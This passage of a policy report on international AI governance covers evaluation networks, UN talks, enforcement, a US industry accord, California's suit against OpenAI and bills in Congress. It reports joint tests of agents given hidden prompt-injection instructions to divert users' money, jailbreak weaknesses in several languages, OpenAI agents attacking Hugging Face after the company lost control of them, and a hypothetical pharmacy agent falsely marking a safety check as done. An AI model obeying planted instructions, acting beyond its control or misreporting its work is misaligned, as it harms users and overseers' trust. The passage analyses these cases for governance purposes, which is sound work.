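The most technical one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government testing institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after talks in San Diego. In 2026 the network completed its first voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's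 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a much wider membership. The United Nations describes it as a platform where every country has a seat and can discuss cooperation and share good practice. Attendance figures for the first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026, start at 2,200 people. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200.

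Among those delegations, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on human rights law, but the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. In written submissions beforehand, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. EJIL: Talk! describes access to AI as the most promising common ground.

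In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results for the first two meetings, including a global framework for evaluating frontier models and a mechanism to help national rules fit together. The first meeting, in Geneva, produced a summary in which the co-chairs acknowledged that participants still disagree about what AI governance should cover, what should come first and which institutions should be in charge. The second meeting, the last that the Dialogue has a mandate to hold, will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also seek agreement on "common understandings" for a wider UN review that September, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains.

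The OECD runs a reporting scheme for a voluntary code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Developers answer the same questions about how they handle risks, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. The scheme makes companies easier to compare, but companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part. GPAI (2026), the OECD's partnership on AI, lists wider participation among its priorities. The organisers updated the scheme in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted the following month did not mention it.

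China supports a UN-centred system and is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which suggests it will do more to share technology than to inspect it. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, with 24 signatories, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A developing country that wants computers and training can now choose between forums, and neither sponsor has much reason to make strict safety rules a condition of joining.

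### What the joint tests found

The network of testing institutes has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Teams compared how their choice of settings affected the results |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English |
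| Mid-2025 | AI agents, on fraud, leaks of private information and hacking | Agents did worse than chatbots, and AI judges often disagreed with people |

Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first exercise. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it and ran the tests on two different platforms, partly to learn how to make such tools work together.

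For the second, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, which a developer that tested only in English could miss.

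The third exercise gave two agents simulated tools and tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly, so the second agent's failure rate of about 77% is not the rate at which it behaved dangerously.

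Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the verdicts. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. When they disagreed, the models were usually too lenient. An institute that relied on them alone would therefore tend to overstate how safe agents were.

No government is known to have changed a rule or ordered a fix because of these results. The institutes did not design the tests for that purpose. The third exercise was aimed at improving evaluation methods, "not ranking models" (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The reports on the second and third exercises call the models "Model A" and "Model B", so a regulator who wanted to act would not have known which company to contact.

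The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the other nine members went ahead. This supports the claim that a loose network can survive the absence of a powerful member. But the network's output has slowed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no joint test published after July 2025, and developers have replaced their leading models several times since then.

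### How one jurisdiction's rules spread

National rules can affect other countries without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, called one way this happens the "Brussels effect". A company may follow one market's strict rules everywhere if that market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions of a product is expensive.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is probably an example of one region's rules affecting users elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies signed it, though Meta refused. The code's safety chapter commits developers to assess their most advanced models for severe risks. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so people in Kenya or Brazil mostly use the same model assessed for the EU. How much the code changed is unclear, since several of these companies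 already ran similar tests.

The effect is weaker for features that a company can easily turn on in a single country or region. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI offered Europeans a new form for objecting to the use of their personal data, and it introduced an age check for Italians. Users elsewhere did not automatically get either. Rules about how developers train and test a model are therefore likely to have more effect abroad than rules about the service around it.

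Governments can also copy each other's laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, much like the EU's rules for high-risk AI. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while the EU's fines can reach millions of euros, so companies have less reason to obey the Korean law.

Copying can also spread mistakes, because governments that rely on the same outdated number all miss the same models. South Korea uses 10^26 training operations as one test for its safety duties, the same number as California's SB 53, although most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer.

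### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to inspect, so they depend on others to find out what a model can do. Adan and colleagues examined the members' roles in the joint tests, along with twelve African evaluation projects. They distinguish deciding what to test from controlling the resources a test needs, such as computers, money and access to the model.

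In the second joint test, Kenyan researchers checked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks and designed the scoring. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were among the people best able to notice this, but they had little control over the scoring.

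Money doesn't fully explain the division of work. Canada has no documented role in running the models either, and the records do not show whether either country chose its part. Good evaluation can also be cheap. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on advanced chips for part of its speech recognition work, and a grant paid for them. It was one of only two African projects in which the researchers controlled both the design and the resources, and those two were the most independent. Control and independence are partly linked by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, the projects that depended on others' resources were at most partly independent.

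Timing also puts the African projects at a disadvantage. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. None of the African projects documented such access, so their findings came after the developer had decided to release the model. Downloadable models are easier to study because a university can test them without asking permission, but once they are released, criminals can use them too.

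Governments can also make demands, but their leverage depends on the size of their market. Suppose meeting a country's rules costs a developer $10 million a year, and the country brings in $3 million in profit before that cost. The developer would do better to leave. If five such countries adopted the same rules, and the developer could comply with all of them for the same $10 million, it would make $5 million by staying. Five different sets of rules might cost it $50 million. Small countries therefore gain more than large ones from common rules, which is a good argument for some centralisation, at least within regions.

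A government can ban a service, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT, but its people then lose a useful tool, and the ban would do little against a model they have already downloaded. A milder option is to buy AI for schools or hospitals only if local researchers have tested it in local languages.

In Geneva, many developing countries asked mainly for access to AI. Adan and colleagues warn that access can leave a country just as dependent if others still set the terms of that access. They want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. The network could make this change in its next exercise without a treaty or a new law.

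### Does cooperation need a crisis first?

Chatham House argues that binding cooperation on many aspects of AI may be impossible until there is a crisis. The United States and China do not trust each other to accept limits on military AI, and countries such as Britain hope that AI will bring economic growth. Experts had long understood the dangers of nuclear accidents and fragile banks, but governments agreed to much stronger international rules only after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. A crisis forces quick decisions and makes it harder for any one country to block them.

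The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face, fits this argument so far. It attracted worldwide attention, but no binding international rule has followed. This is weak evidence, because five months is a short time for diplomacy and the attack injured nobody.

Waiting for a disaster is still a poor plan. After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to adopt a treaty requiring countries to warn others about nuclear accidents that could affect them. They could move that fast because the IAEA had existed since 1957 and had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before the disaster. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) notes that governments often respond to unexpected events with existing institutions and texts because this is quicker than inventing new ones. Institutions are also hard to change, so a design that officials improvise in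 a panic may last for decades. Chatham House largely agrees, writing that the quality of the rules after a crisis depends heavily on the preparation before it.

However, having a forum already in place doesn't guarantee quick agreement. The World Health Organization was more than seventy years old when COVID-19 appeared, but its members took over five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, in May 2025. That agreement dealt with expensive and divisive questions, such as how to share vaccines, while the first treaty after Chernobyl mainly required countries to pass on information.

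For AI, a similarly narrow duty would be the easiest to prepare. Countries could promise to warn each other when an AI agent has broken into foreign computers or a developer has lost control of a dangerous model. Officials could agree now on what counts as such an event, whom to call and how quickly. The testing institutes could draft the technical details, but China is not in their network, so the UN Dialogue would be a better place to negotiate the promise. The duty would require little of Washington or Beijing, and it would help most in countries that now learn about such events from the news.

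## What legal powers do these approaches depend on?

Nobody has to act on a scenario, an assessor's report or a citizens' recommendation unless a law or contract requires it. Supporters describe the new approaches as complements to existing mechanisms, and most of the successful cases had a legal power behind them. Biologists followed the Asilomar precautions partly because the NIH could withhold their grants, and Gujarat's factories reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Google's Project Zero is an exception because it relies on the threat of publication.

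### Persuasion with penalties behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) arranges a regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base because it should settle most cases. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence.

The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to tougher measures when a company refuses to cooperate, and eases off when the company puts things right. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing everyone from the start would make well-meaning companies defensive, while persuasion alone would let dishonest ones take advantage. Companies listen to advice partly because they know the regulator can punish them if they don't.

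The middle steps matter because regulators may not dare to use the top one. Closing a company whose models run in hospitals and banks would hurt many other people, so the threat is hard to believe. Suppose a safety test would cost a developer $10 million. If the developer sees a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion fine for skipping it, the expected cost is $5 million, which is too little to deter the developer. A 40% chance of a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer runs the test.

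Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to have legal rights to see the regulator's information, join its negotiations and take companies to court. This form of distributed oversight would stop a regulator that had become too friendly with a company from quietly letting it off.

Climbing the pyramid takes time, which is a problem when harm is irreversible. If a developer is about to publish a dangerous model as a file that anyone can copy, a warning letter is no use, so the regulator needs the power to start near the top.

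### Four powers

Authorities may need to demand information, stop a release, punish a company or make it compensate victims. The new approaches mostly have to rely on other sources for these legal powers.

| Approach | What it supplies | Demand information | Stop a release | Punish | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Earlier warnings and prepared responses | No | No | No | No |
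| Distributed oversight | More chances to notice and confirm a problem | Only where a law or contract gives access | Only if one of the bodies is a regulator | Mostly through bad publicity | Only through the courts |
| Participation | Judgements about which risks people will accept | No | Only if a law gives the panel a veto | No | No |

### Following one hazard

Suppose pharmacies start using an AI agent to renew prescriptions. When a patient's record is very long, the agent sometimes marks the check for dangerous drug combinations as done without doing it.

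A government foresight unit notices three complaints from pharmacists on an online forum. To find out how many such cases there are, someone needs the power to demand the agent's records. Without that power, the unit can only add the agent to a list of developments to watch.

If the records suggest a fault, an outside assessor tries to reproduce it. The assessor needs a legal right to test the version that pharmacies use, with the same instructions and tools, and to report the result. An assessor who can test only the developer's public chatbot may find nothing wrong, and the developer can then cite that result as evidence of safety.

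Suppose a pharmacy's software agent renews a painkiller for a patient on blood thinners, who ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. The law needs to require the pharmacy and the developer to report the case, or the hospital may treat the bleeding without anyone connecting it to the software. The regulator that receives the report needs the power to suspend the agent. Otherwise, pharmacies can keep using it during the investigation.

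Engineers reduce the fault but can't eliminate it, and automatic renewal also helps people who would otherwise run out of medicine. A citizens' panel recommends keeping automatic renewal for most drugs but having a pharmacist approve every renewal of a blood thinner. For this to have an effect, the government needs a legal duty to respond to the panel, so that officials can't ignore its report. It also needs the power to turn the panel's advice into a rule, because otherwise the developer can refuse to change anything even if officials agree with the panel.

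To get compensation, the injured patient still has to bring a liability claim, and the patient's lawyers will need the same records the foresight unit wanted at the beginning.

Better foresight may achieve little if nobody can demand access for the outside test, because one weak step limits the whole sequence. As an invented example, suppose three of the four steps each have a 90% chance of leading to the next stage, but the outside test has only a 20% chance because the developer controls access. The warning then gets through all four steps about 15% of the time (0.9³ × 0.2). Perfecting the other three steps would raise this only to 20%, while raising the test's chance to 90% would raise it to about 66%.

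### A promise with dates

The US federal government is trying a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX.

Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of checks in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

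The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some with a White House task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance

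The word "aim" comes from the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone outside it learning whether its controls are effective.

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep their promise, they will hire auditors within about three months of signing, while California has until 2028 to certify outside verifiers under SB 813. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

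But the accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord also lets companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The accord is the base of the pyramid, with no agreed next step. The federal government has some strong powers, but they may not fit the problem. According to the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Lieu wants a law written for the purpose, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

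### California goes to court

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The other, from 1872, lets public officials act against a "public nuisance", meaning something that interferes with rights the community shares.

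Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

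California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also wants $2,500 for every proven violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The size of the penalty will depend mostly on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted misleading statements to a million people, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against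 Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on more than 240,000 misleading communications counted separately.

A lawsuit can also force a company to reveal information. METR investigated the same attack, but on terms that excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question staff under oath, including about those safeguards. They may need these powers because, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered earlier subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

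Liability has its own weaknesses. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, but a judgment could take years. For example, Santa Clara County in California started a public nuisance case against lead paint makers in 2000, and it ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Penalties from Bonta's suit also would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim. Duball describes a separate class action over the attack, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers argue under a computer crime law that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI.

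The threat of such cases may still affect companies before any court rules. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply when a chatbot causes harm. This gives the company a reason to be careful but little guidance on which precautions would be enough.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed filling in the pyramid's missing steps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

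| Bill | Who would test models | Before a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Introduced in the House in July and since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer of an advanced model would need approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
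| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not after release. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have less need to argue that the developer was responsible for an agent's unplanned act.

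The draft also addresses the pacing problem by slowing the technology. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 15 in 18 months (6^1.5).

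None of the three is close to becoming law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte. The revised version comes from his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, as Targeted News Service reported. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

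Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Do promises crowd out law?

Critics worry that voluntary measures replace binding ones. An accord may reduce the pressure on a government to legislate, and companies can offer just enough to keep that pressure low. In a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards.

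Senator Schiff draws the same lesson from social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), blaming Congress for leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the companies' promises caused the inaction, because Congress might have failed to agree anyway.

There is better evidence from the chemical industry that promises can be weak when there is no penalty for breaking them. American manufacturers adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care a few years after the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, and for its first decade members faced no real sanction for ignoring it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside the programme. They could measure this because a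 1986 federal law required factories to report their toxic releases, and without a legal power to demand that information, the programme might have looked like a success.

The AI accord has not clearly displaced any law so far. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The accord came twelve days later, so it can't have caused that delay. In the ten weeks after the accord, California sued OpenAI and members of Congress proposed tougher bills than before. Ten weeks is a short period, though, and the accord may still give a reluctant legislator an excuse to vote no.

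Industry practice may also displace law more subtly, by setting the upper limit for what legislators will pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Critics would expect this pattern if companies' promises set the terms of debate, but it also fits the view that voluntary practice makes binding law possible by showing that companies can operate under it. California's SB 53, for example, created a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, which some developers were already doing.

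A company that breaks a published commitment may also face a claim for deception, with the commitment as evidence. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control. The risk of such claims gives the accord more legal force than its text suggests, but it also gives companies a reason to make their next promises vaguer.

A weak federal law could also override stronger state laws. Mollenkamp reported in June that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act, which she is sponsoring, "a floor – not a ceiling".

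### Does early law fix mistakes in place?

The opposite worry is that legislators will write bad rules early and then be unable to repeal them. In 1865 the British Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, required someone to walk ahead of every road locomotive with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front, and the rule came to cover light motor cars too, until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

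The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. Congress could change the number only by passing another law.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July bill, thinks the bill's design reduces this danger. Licensed outside experts would make many of the technical decisions, and Congress could replace the few outdated passages without rebuilding the rest. But someone would have to check that these experts, like any private regulators who compete for business, were not too lenient.

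Small firms have a more immediate concern, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of any size. A $5 million audit would take 10% of a company's yearly revenue if it earns $50 million, but only 0.05% if it earns $10 billion. Evidence from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests that the concern is justified for broad rules. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and roughly halved the number of new ones.

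The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the AI bills target a few very large developers. The July FRONTIER bill put its heavier duties on companies that spend large sums on AI development, which Rep. Obernolte's office presented as a way to spare smaller innovators. An earlier federal draft excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

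The worry about legislating early is more serious for some powers than for others. A duty to keep records and report near misses costs fairly little and is unlikely to lock in a bad design, so there is little reason to delay it. An emergency order affects one model at a time, and officials can withdraw it, though a mistaken order could cost a developer months of sales. A general approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's carries the most risk, because a regulator that chose a poor test would apply it to every advanced model. The regulator could then hold back safe models and approve dangerous ones.
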